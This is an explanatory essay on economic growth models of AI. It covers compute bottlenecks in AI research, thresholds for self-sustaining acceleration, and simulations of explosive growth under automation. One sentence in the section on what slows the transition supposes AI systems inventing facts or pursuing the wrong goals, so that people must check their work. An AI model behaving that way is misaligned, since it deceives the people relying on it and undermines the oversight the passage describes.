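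Suppose a drug takes five years of laboratory work and seven years of testing in people. If AI made the laboratory work instantaneous, the drug would arrive after seven years instead of twelve. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the laboratory work alone can make development at most about 1.7 times faster.

AI could also increase the number of new drugs by choosing better candidates for human trials. Historically, only about one in ten drugs that enter these trials reaches the market, so most of the money and most of the patients go to drugs that fail. Raising the success rate to three in ten would triple the number of new drugs, even if no trial finished sooner. Smarter analysts did the same for the drug company when they doubled the value of each laboratory run. Better selection is probably the most promising use of cheap thinking in medicine, but it depends on whether the information needed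 to predict failure already exists. If the only way to learn that a drug damages the liver is to give it to people, better analysis of existing data won't help.

The evidence so far suggests that these gains depend on prior knowledge. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews studies which found that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and in firms with enough expertise to weed out false leads. The most novel drugs have few predecessors for a model to learn from, so someone has to run the experiments.

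In other sciences, AI seems to increase the number of papers but narrow the range of topics they cover. One study in the review, by Hao and colleagues, used data on papers published between 1980 and 2025. It found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. AI probably didn't cause the whole difference in output, because productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Papers are also an intermediate product, like lines of code, and the software evidence showed that little of such a gain may reach the finished product.

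The narrowing suggests that scientists go where data is plentiful, because AI works best there. But this narrowing isn't inevitable. After AlphaFold2's release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures grew relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. AlphaFold2 supplied structural data that people hadn't collected.

Bazzichi and colleagues add a reason why firms might choose less ambitious projects even if AI made ambitious ones easier. In their model, a successful innovator earns monopoly profits until a competitor invents something better. AI helps firms combine ideas from distant fields, which encourages ambitious research at first. But it also helps competitors, so each monopoly ends sooner and a big, risky project has less time to earn profits. Past a certain level of automation, firms can switch to small, safe improvements. Knowledge may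 still grow faster because firms make more of these improvements. The switch is a theoretical possibility, and the model doesn't show that any industry has reached that point.

### Computing power in AI research

AI research matters more than its size suggests, because better AI could speed up every other field. Although researchers do all of it on computers, it differs from mathematics because they can't tell whether most ideas work until they have trained a model, which takes computing power. If thinking can't replace those experiments, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would be limited by the experiments they could run, like the drug company's analysts.

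In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure σ between researchers and computing power. They apply the chair-factory method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, comparing the ratio of computing power to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. They estimate that σ is 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes.

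Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of computing power. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers must run some tests at close to full scale. The largest models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive even while computing got cheaper. Allowing for this lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

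The two estimates imply very different speed-ups. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose AI did all of the researchers' work for free and the other two thirds went on computing power at today's prices. By the formula behind the table, progress would be 1.5 times as fast at σ = 0 and 2.25 times as fast at σ = 0.5. At σ = 2.58, the speed-up would have no limit.

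Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu inferred the data on research computing from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, applying that ratio to every company and every year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The 2024 ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%.

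There is still some reason to prefer the near-zero estimate. If raw computing power were the right input to measure, adding the size of the largest models to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. This is stronger evidence against the estimate of 2.58 than it is for an estimate of zero.

Whitfill and Wu also derive what each value of σ would mean for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion can happen as long as AI's growing research effort outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, the fixed number of experiments eventually caps research effort, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI,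 which evidently hasn't happened.

The thought experiment assumes a fixed stock of chips, but the world's AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. AI research could therefore keep advancing even if σ were zero, at a pace that would depend on how fast companies can build data centres.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

AI already helps to improve AI, but that isn't enough for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power. For that, each improvement has to speed up the search for the next one by more than enough to offset its extra difficulty. They estimate the threshold by following one improvement round the loop:

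1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while companies' research effort has also roughly tripled each year. So 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency.
2. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to make research about twice as productive.
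4. That works out at roughly 15% more research effort for each point on the index.

The observed figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI may have had almost no effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to 9% growth per point, compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

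Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely exaggerated. Technical workers in a broader METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' work is also just one part of AI research, so a gain in their productivity overstates the gain in research as a whole.

However, 9% is an average over a period, and AI became much more useful towards the end of it. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. The return on the latest point may be well above the average, but nobody outside the companies has the data to measure it.

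The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but published estimates range from 1.5 to 10 times. If research effort still tripled each year, the slowest rate would raise the threshold to about 42%, and the fastest would lower it to about 7%, below the 9%. So the conclusion that AI research has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

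A separate calculation from October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits AI's contribution into the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do and the amount of work they do with each chip. An explosion requires both to increase fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if AI only takes over more tasks, the same chips are spread over more work.

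The paper uses METR's time horizons to measure how quickly AI takes over tasks. Given how human work is spread across short and long tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. At the recent pace, the limit that human tasks place on research rises 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency improves only 1.07 times as fast as required, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. When the paper varies all its inputs within the published estimates, both rates are fast enough for an explosion in 49% of cases. The paper warns against reading that figure as a probability, since it mostly reflects poor measurement of efficiency.

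The σ of 0.61 in this calculation comes from another growth model, not from data on AI research. More seriously, the model used here leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. An explosion is possible even with σ below 1 because AI can shrink the bottleneck of human tasks by learning to do them. AI can't take over an experiment in the same way; it can only design one that needs less computing power or work out the result in advance. If full-scale experiments are as hard to replace as the near-zero estimate implies, meeting both conditions wouldn't be enough for an explosion.

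Progress could also accelerate in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of a model than others, especially where a quick test shows whether a change worked. Some of these improvements have a ceiling. If a piece of code already runs at half of the maximum possible speed, for example, AI can at most double its speed. Each spurt would end when the parts that AI can't improve began to limit progress.

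Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in skills that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. AI might then solve long-standing mathematical problems and find new materials by simulation, while fields where results are harder to check moved slowly. The broader abilities could follow if the narrower systems discovered, say, a way for AI to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do. Without such a discovery, AI research could accelerate for years while drug trials and most other work continued at close to their old pace.

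## When automation of the remaining tasks makes growth explosive

If AI and robots could also run drug trials, building sites and care homes, no kind of work would depend on people any more. Countries could then add workers the way they add machines, by using output to build them. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that this change could raise growth to 30% a year even without further technological progress.

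Electricity, cars and computers left labour as the one major input that investment couldn't increase. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore don't treat the long record of 2% growth as strong evidence about AI that can do every job.

### The price of an AI worker

In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, investment adds both machines and AI workers, so growth depends on what an AI worker costs. They use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the chip prices of the time, this much computing power cost about $15,000. An economy that invests 20% of its output, as many Western countries have done, would then grow about 30% a year.

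The result is sensitive to the estimate of how much computing the brain does. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only about 6%. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. But Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would make computing ten times cheaper in just over eight years. AI may also need far more or far less computing than a brain for the same job, and the $15,000 figure doesn't include a robot body.

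The number of AI workers would be small at first. The revised version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) estimates that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, if the software were as efficient as a human brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the stock of chips kept doubling every ten months, as it had been, the number of AI workers would match the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion in about seven years.

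More workers also don't automatically make people richer. If the world's population and output both doubled, income per person would stay the same. AI workers would presumably consume little, so the existing population would have to want far more of everything to absorb the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this would make explosive growth much harder if AI couldn't also speed up research. But they point out that giving everyone the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over and require no new technology. Some of what the wealthy buy, such as a house by the sea, is much harder to supply to everyone.

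### Growth when capital does everything

To find the growth rate once machines do all the work, let K be the value of all capital, including chips and robots, and let a be the annual output of each unit of capital.

1. Output is a × K.
2. People invest a share s of output, which adds s × a × K to the capital stock.
3. Wear removes a share d of the stock, or d × K.
4. Capital therefore grows at a rate of s × a − d, and so does output, because it is proportional to capital.

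The table uses 5% for wear.

| Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth if people invest 20% | Growth if people invest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 30% |
| 1.05 | 16% | 48% |
| 1.75 | 30% | 83% |

The United States produces about $29 trillion a year with about $70 trillion of capital, or about $0.40 of annual output per dollar of capital. If machines did all the work but this ratio stayed the same, growth would be an ordinary 3%. At today's rate of investment, full automation would therefore make growth explosive only if each dollar of capital also produced more than four times as much as it does now.

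Binder estimates that a fully automated industrial complex could double in about a year by reinvesting everything, which corresponds to the 1.05 in the third row. That figure is more than twice today's average, but it gives only 16% growth if people invest 20% of output. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 worker corresponds to 1.5, and allowing for 5% wear lowers their growth estimate from 30% to 25%.

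People might invest more than 20% when returns are this high. In a standard model of saving, consumption grows at

(return on capital − impatience) ÷ η,

where η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a rising one. Suppose capital yields 0.7, or 65% after wear, impatience is 2% a year and η is 2. Consumption then grows by about 32% a year, which requires people to invest about half of output. Some East Asian countries have saved 40%, so half isn't absurd. People who own capital also tend to save more than people who live on wages, and they would receive most of the income. But nobody has seen how a population behaves when savings earn 65% a year. People who expect to be far richer soon may prefer to spend now.

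### Adding the feedback from ideas

Growth speeds up over time if new ideas keep raising the output of each unit of capital. If that output starts at 0.4 and rises 2% a year, and people invest 20% of total output, the economy's growth rate is 3% at first, 11% after 35 years and 30% after about 75. If output per unit of capital rises 10% a year instead, growth reaches 30% in about 15 years.

Growth can accelerate without limit even if machines do only some of the work, because better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more machines for research. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that partly automating both production and research can be enough. In Trammell and Korinek's version, the number of people is fixed and σ is 1. Output is A × K^α, where A is the level of technology, K is capital and α is capital's share of income.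 Technology grows at a rate proportional to K^ξ ÷ A^β, where ξ is capital's share in research and β measures how much harder ideas become to find.

1. If capital keeps pace with output, K is proportional to A × K^α, and so to A^(1/(1−α)).
2. Putting this into the second formula makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).
3. If ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and in the model output becomes infinite at a definite date.
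4. If ξ/(1 − α) equals β, growth is steady. If it is smaller, growth fades unless the population grows.

Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy suggest that β is about 3 if doubling all research inputs doubles the rate of progress. The condition then becomes ξ > 3 × (1 − α).

| Capital's share in production | Share in research above which growth accelerates without limit |
|---|---|
| 33% | 200%, so impossible |
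| 67% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 15% |

The first row is close to today's economy, in which even fully automated research couldn't make growth explosive. The last row allows for land and other natural resources, whose share of income is now below 5%. If their share stayed at 5%, machines could still do enough for growth to accelerate without limit. That would be harder if their share grew as they became scarce.

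How soon growth becomes explosive can vary widely even when the condition is met. Suppose machines do all research, technology initially improves 1% a year, 20% of output is invested, capital depreciates 5% a year, and automation brings no immediate jump in output. If capital's share in production is 70%, growth takes roughly 700 years to rise from about 3% to 30% a year. If the share is 90%, it takes about a century. A sudden fall in the price of robots or research would shorten the wait, but much of the acceleration would then come from that fall.

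### Several technologies at once

The calculation above treats technology as a single quantity, but AI progress depends on better chips and better software. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek that generalises the condition to cover both.

Improvements in chips and software can together produce explosive growth even when neither could alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both, and 1% more research eventually makes software 0.6% more efficient. The same number of chips can then run 0.6% more AI researchers. Software alone can't sustain an explosion, because each round of improvement adds less than the one before. But if 1% more research also makes chips 0.6% better, the two gains add up to 1.2% more researchers, and each round adds more than the last.

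Estimated returns to research are higher for chips and software than for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek report that chip efficiency grew about five times as fast as the workforce improving it, and software efficiency somewhat faster than the number of AI researchers. That would mean a combined return of 6 or more, compared with about one third for the whole economy. The figure of 5 for chips is probably too high because it includes gains from what chip researchers learned from other industries. In addition, better chip designs raise computing power only once factories build the new chips.

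A bottleneck weakens this loop. If AI accounts for 80% of research costs and human work or laboratory time for the rest, 1% more AI researchers produce only 0.8% more effective research. With σ at 0.5, AI's share shrinks as AI becomes more abundant. Even a combined return of 6 would no longer sustain the acceleration once the number of AI researchers had grown about 20-fold, because AI's share would have fallen to one sixth. AI would have to take over more of the remaining work for the acceleration to continue.

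Research may also need information that only the rest of the economy produces. If AI learns mostly from records of how people and machines do their jobs, a million brilliant AI researchers would eventually have to wait for new records. Trammell and Korinek point out that research would then keep pace with output rather than with computing power.

So automating research alone could easily fail to make growth explosive. If Bloom and colleagues' estimate is right and labour is still scarce in production, it would raise the long-run rate of technological progress by only 50%, from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it. There could still be a large burst of progress before the rate settles at that level, which could help people invent machines that automate production too.

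### When people keep some of the work

The long-run outcome depends on whether machines eventually do every task. The table compares three cases, with tasks as complements unless otherwise noted.

| Human tasks in the long run | Long-run growth | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | s × a − d, and rising if ideas improve | Falls to zero |
| A fixed set | Limited by the growth of human output in those tasks | Stays above zero |
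| A share that shrinks by a constant percentage each year | That percentage ÷ (1 − σ) | Stays above zero |

If some tasks can only be done by people, output can't grow indefinitely unless people get better at those tasks or more people do them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only when machines take over the last of these tasks.

Permanent human tasks don't always prevent fast growth. In Bara's model, where σ is 1 and physical work's share of spending stays at half, total output grows 11% a year even if the output of physical work never grows. If computing power grew 60% a year, total output would grow 30%.

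The third case is easy to mistake for full automation because people end up doing very few of the tasks. If σ is 0.3 and machines take over 1.4% of people's remaining tasks each year, growth is 2%. After 200 years people do only 6% of all tasks, but growth is still 2%. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, workers still receive about two thirds of income as their share of tasks approaches zero, because the few things they do are essential and expensive.

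For growth of 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 21% of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that they took over 1.7% a year from 1950 to 2023. Investment would also have to increase the capital stock by 30% a year, so growth would still depend on the yield from the earlier formula. If automation outpaced investment, there wouldn't be enough machines for all the tasks they could do, and growth would be the same as when capital does everything.

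It would be hard to tell from statistics which of these cases an economy was in. An economy with 90% of its tasks automated might be five years from automating the rest, or it might have reached its limit.

### Work that growth can do without

Restrepo argues that some human work could remain forever without slowing growth. He calls work a "bottleneck" if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or its marginal product, also does. Work is "supplementary" if output can keep growing while both stay bounded. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy and food, maintaining infrastructure, and science. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

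Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is wider than the one used so far, because it includes tasks that don't cap output but become ever more valuable as output grows. In a CES function with one finite σ, every task is a bottleneck by this definition, even when σ is above 1. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power, together with the energy and machines it controls, could do any task. As a bottleneck task becomes more valuable, machines therefore eventually become the cheaper way to do it. Supplementary work never becomes valuable enough to justify the computing power, so people can keep doing it.

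Once machines do all bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe this growth as decoupled from human labour. A worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power that could replace them, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. Total wages are still higher than before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

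If machines also do science, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power. With β at 3, output would grow 30% a year if computing power grew 22.5% a year. Restrepo concludes that automating science needn't make growth accelerate without limit, since that would require computing power to grow explosively. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu let a richer economy buy more computing power. If his model did the same, higher output would pay for more computing power, which would raise output further, and growth could accelerate.

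Restrepo's argument is most doubtful for human services. He suggests that a tireless AI therapist with the knowledge of the world's best experts would make up for any lack of human touch. That may be true for patients who want to get better, but not for people who want a human priest. If they were willing to pay ever more for a human priest as they got richer, the priest's work would meet Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, and machines could never take it over.

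### Fast growth towards a ceiling

Even if some tasks stay human forever, the economy could grow very fast on the way to its ceiling. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, σ is 0.3, and all tasks start with the same amount of input and equal weight.

1. Set output today at 1. As ρ is −2.33, the 95% of tasks with unlimited output drop out of the CES formula.
2. If workers stay where they are, the other 5% of tasks get the same input as before. Output is 0.05^(1/ρ), or 3.6.
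3. If all workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 times as much labour. Output is 20 × 3.6, or 72.

The next table gives the same calculation for other shares of human tasks, with the annual growth rate if the rise takes ten years.

| Tasks left to people | Output if workers stay put | Growth per year | Output if all workers move | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 | 6% | 7.2 | 22% |
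| 10% | 2.7 | 10% | 27 | 39% |
| 5% | 3.6 | 14% | 72 | 53% |
| 1% | 7.2 | 22% | 720 | 93% |

Whether workers move makes a larger difference than anything else in the table. With 5% of tasks left, the economy grows explosively over the decade if all workers move, and at less than half the explosive rate if none do. In practice, some would move and others wouldn't.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a σ as low as 0.3 unlikely. At σ = 0.5, within their preferred range, the figures for 5% would be 20-fold and 400-fold. But they take that range from studies of machines and workers, which can overstate σ between tasks.

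Assuming infinite productivity also exaggerates what AI could do. If AI raised the output of the automated tasks tenfold, total output would rise only about tenfold, even if all workers moved to the remaining 5% of tasks. A hundredfold increase would raise total output to about 62 times its starting level, close to the 72 times reached with infinite productivity. The automated tasks would also need more machines, energy and materials, and supplying them within ten years may be the hardest condition to meet.

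Growth would probably speed up as automation progressed. If machines took over the same number of tasks each year and workers moved to other tasks immediately, output would grow by about 20% a year in the first five years and more than fourfold in the tenth year. Because the tasks are complementary, automating the last ones raises output far more than automating the first. Slow growth in the early years would therefore be weak evidence against a later explosion.

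### What slows the transition

Growth averages less than 30% a year if a 72-fold rise takes more than about 16 years, or a 3.6-fold rise more than five. If the rises took 40 years, roughly the delay between the first power stations and electricity's main boost to growth, growth would average 11% and 3% a year respectively.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the whole transition could take much longer than 40 years. They cite studies suggesting that AI able to do everything would need at most about ten billion times the training computation of the first AI to affect the economy noticeably. Better chips, better software and more spending could close that gap in a few decades. This argument covers when AI becomes capable of the work, but firms would still have to buy the machines, redesign their workplaces and persuade customers to accept the change.

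The pace also depends on whether computing power or know-how is scarce. In Restrepo's model, scarce computing power makes firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that take the least computing. If computing is plentiful, each breakthrough automates a task at once, and wages can jump or fall suddenly.

Unreliable AI would slow growth by leaving more tasks to people. If AI systems invented facts or pursued the wrong goals, firms would need people to check their work or make the important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as an increase in the share of tasks that people do. If supervision kept that share at 25%, output would rise at most sevenfold, according to the table.

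Governments could use the law to keep people doing some tasks. They could require a person's supervision in courts and hospitals, make it expensive to train large models, or restrict the data that companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards for allowing AI would be enormous and training gets cheaper every year. They expect regulation to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took the workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Parliament had given up the restrictions by the 1840s.

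The English example is only partly relevant, because England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners while using it freely at home. A rule that only a human doctor may prescribe drugs is much easier to enforce, since hospitals are easy to inspect and doctors have good reason to defend the rule. Such rules can last for decades, and with σ at 0.3, a few of them in essential sectors could lower the ceiling considerably.

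But the rules on what AI may do would differ between countries. Suppose a country with 5% of world output allowed AI to do everything and grew 30% a year, while the rest of the world grew 2%. Within about 12 years it would produce half of the world's output, and world growth would be about 16% a year. That assumes it could get the minerals, chips and machine tools it needed, some of which only a few other countries produce.

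## Why growth models give such different forecasts

Simulations that combine these forces give very different dates for when growth speeds up. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth in US income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the automation of the past. In Epoch AI's GATE model, world output is already growing 23% a year in 2027. Yet both models treat tasks as complements, and in both a richer economy can pay for better machines, which then take over more work.

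### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the task model from their historical accounting, with σ at 0.3. The economy invests 20% of its output in machines and spends another fixed share on research. Research adds to a single stock of ideas, which makes machines better at every task and people slightly better.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of parameters. In the first, AI continues the past, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in US private business since 1950. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, which gained 9.5 points a year on people. These are the results in the version of March 2026:

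| | AI continues the past | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Date of infinite income | None for at least a century | Around 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible. The model omits limits on land, energy and minerals, so the date marks when its equations stop describing an economy.

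The result in each column also depends on whether people keep some tasks forever. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, and income never becomes infinite. If machines take over every task, growth explodes even in the first column, though only in the next century. There, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for about 75 years.

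### The returns measure Φ

Whether growth explodes when people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). Suppose output rises by 1%. Φ is the further percentage rise that this eventually causes by paying for research. For the first set of parameters:

1. Research spending rises 1% along with output. Because ideas get harder to find, this eventually adds only a third of a percent to the stock of ideas.
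2. Each 1% of extra ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and machines 4.13% better.
3. Capital's share of income settles at about 36.4%. Counting the extra machines that higher output pays for, 1% more ideas therefore raises output by 0.5 + (0.364 ÷ 0.636) × 4.13, or 2.86%.
4. A third of 2.86% is 0.95%, so Φ is 0.95.

In the second set, 1% more ideas makes machines 9.96% better, and the same steps give a Φ of 2.06. Each round of growth then causes a round about twice as large, which is why income becomes infinite. With Φ at 0.95, each round is slightly smaller than the last, and growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth, n:

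growth of income per person = Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ).

If the population grows 1% a year, this comes to 19%. So even in the cautious simulation, growth approaches a rate far above anything the United States has seen, though extremely slowly. The 19% is also very sensitive to Φ. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 32% if Φ were 0.97, and no data would let us measure Φ precisely enough to tell these values apart.

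### Why the approach is slow

In both simulations, ideas initially grow 1% a year, but they get harder to find so quickly that research spending has to rise 3% a year to maintain that pace. In the simulation where AI continues past trends, total output initially grows 3% a year (2% per person plus 1% population growth). Research spending therefore rises just fast enough that the growth of ideas hardly changes.

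In the computer case, output initially grows about 5.2% a year, 2.2 points more than needed. The growth rate of ideas then rises from 1% to about 1.02% in the first year. The process is self-reinforcing, but it starts from such a small base that it takes decades to become dramatic, even with Φ above 2.

Complementary tasks also hold growth back, since better machines add less and less until they take on new work.

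### Revisions to the model

The forecasts have changed with each version of the paper. The Jones and Tonetti draft of January 2026 had income 19% above trend in 2060 if automation continued as before, compared with 13% in March. In slides from May, Jones gives 15% for what appears to be the same year. He also renames the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and makes it faster:

| Fast case | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 | Income in 2040 compared with trend |
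|---|---|---|---|
| March, computer industry | 6.1% | 9.6% | 2.4 times |
| May, Moore's Law Everywhere | 7.3% | 13.0% | 3.2 times |

The slides mark these points but don't give the years. Bayesian Investor dates the 13% to 2040, and with that date the other figures fit the March dates.

σ seems to have fallen to 0.2 in the meantime. Bayesian Investor reports that value, and a calculation from Jones's journal article implies it. As Conversable Economist describes the calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. That is the answer at σ = 0.2, while σ = 0.3 would give 35%. A lower σ should slow growth, yet the May forecasts are higher than those from March, so other parameters must have changed by more than enough to offset it. Jones and Tonetti published the paper again in November 2026, this time as a National Bureau of Economic Research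 working paper.

### GATE

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is a growth model whose workforce consists of people and AI. The AI part grows as investors pay for more and better chips and for better algorithms. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain what they learned from running the model.

With the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of the tasks people do. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to do about 50% to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth, but not so early.

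They then made the model less favourable to growth in three ways:

- AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three changes and 40% of tasks automated, growth is 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. It still becomes explosive around full automation.

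Potlogea and Ho call their model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They are also puzzled that its optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is fifty times the $500 billion Stargate project, one of the largest AI investment plans at the time. The figure is this high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so it is worth investing a great deal to reach full automation sooner. Adding the first two changes to the model lowers optimal investment only to about 15% of world output.

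They suggest that investors may fear regulation or taxes, or may see problems that the model leaves out, such as the cost of robots. Whatever the reason, if people invest far less than is optimal in the model, the growth it forecasts will arrive later, because investment increases the number of AI workers.

Some critics find GATE too aggressive because it leaves out the slow spread of technology between firms, the robots needed for manual work and the market power of AI companies. Others find it too cautious because, in the model, AI can't rapidly improve its own software without more chips, and total factor productivity never grows. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be nearly certain either way.

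### How much σ explains

GATE's σ is 0.61, about twice Jones and Tonetti's. The gain from making some tasks infinitely productive depends on the exponent in the earlier formula, σ/(1 − σ), which differs between the two models by much more than σ does. The last three columns show the highest possible output, as a multiple of today's, if workers stay in their current tasks.

| Model | σ | σ/(1 − σ) | 30% of tasks | 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks |
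|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, later value | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| Jones and Tonetti, March | 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| GATE | 0.61 | 1.54 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 35 |

The percentages are shares of cost. The comparison is slightly inexact because GATE's σ applies only to tasks that people do today, whereas Jones and Tonetti's also covers tasks that machines already do.

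σ matters most late in the transition. GATE's ceiling is about one and a half times as high as the March model's when 30% of tasks are automated, and 13 times as high when 90% are. Erdil and Besiroglu found something similar when they held the total gain from full automation at 100-fold and varied σ. The lower they set σ, the more of the growth came near the end.

GATE is also less sensitive to σ than it appears from the table. Potlogea and Ho report that even much stronger bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration in the first five years, so something else must explain most of the early gap.

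### The speed of automation

The two models count automated tasks differently. Jones and Tonetti include every task machines have taken over since before 1950, which puts the automated share of US private business at 81% in 2023. GATE starts with the work people do today and counts a task as automated once AI can do it. By Jones and Tonetti's count, automating 30% of today's human tasks would raise the automated share only from 81% to 87%.

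That would take 21 years at the historical rate of 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, and nine years at the computer case's rate of 4%. In GATE, it seems to take about three years, because growth passes 20% at roughly that level of automation and is already 23% in 2027. This implies a rate of about 12% of the remaining tasks a year.

As long as capital's share of income stays constant, automation raises the annual growth of income per person by the yearly automation rate divided by (1 − σ). The table shows how many percentage points this adds as the two causes, the automation rate and σ, vary separately.

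| Remaining tasks automated each year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 4% | 5 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 12% | 15 | 17 | 30 |

Replacing Jones and Tonetti's σ with GATE's multiplies the contribution by 1.8, while replacing their historical rate of automation with GATE's multiplies it by 7. The speed of automation is therefore the larger cause of the gap, at least in the early years.

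We can't tell from past growth alone which σ is right. Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with a σ of 0.3, automating 1.7% of remaining tasks a year contributed 2.4 points to growth. With a σ of 0.61, automating just under 1% a year would have contributed the same amount. Choosing between the two values requires a reliable count of automated tasks, and their count comes from ChatGPT. If that count is right, a σ of 0.61 would mean that something else reduced growth by about two points a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. But if machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, a σ of 0.61 would fit past growth well.

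### AI workers as a separate stock

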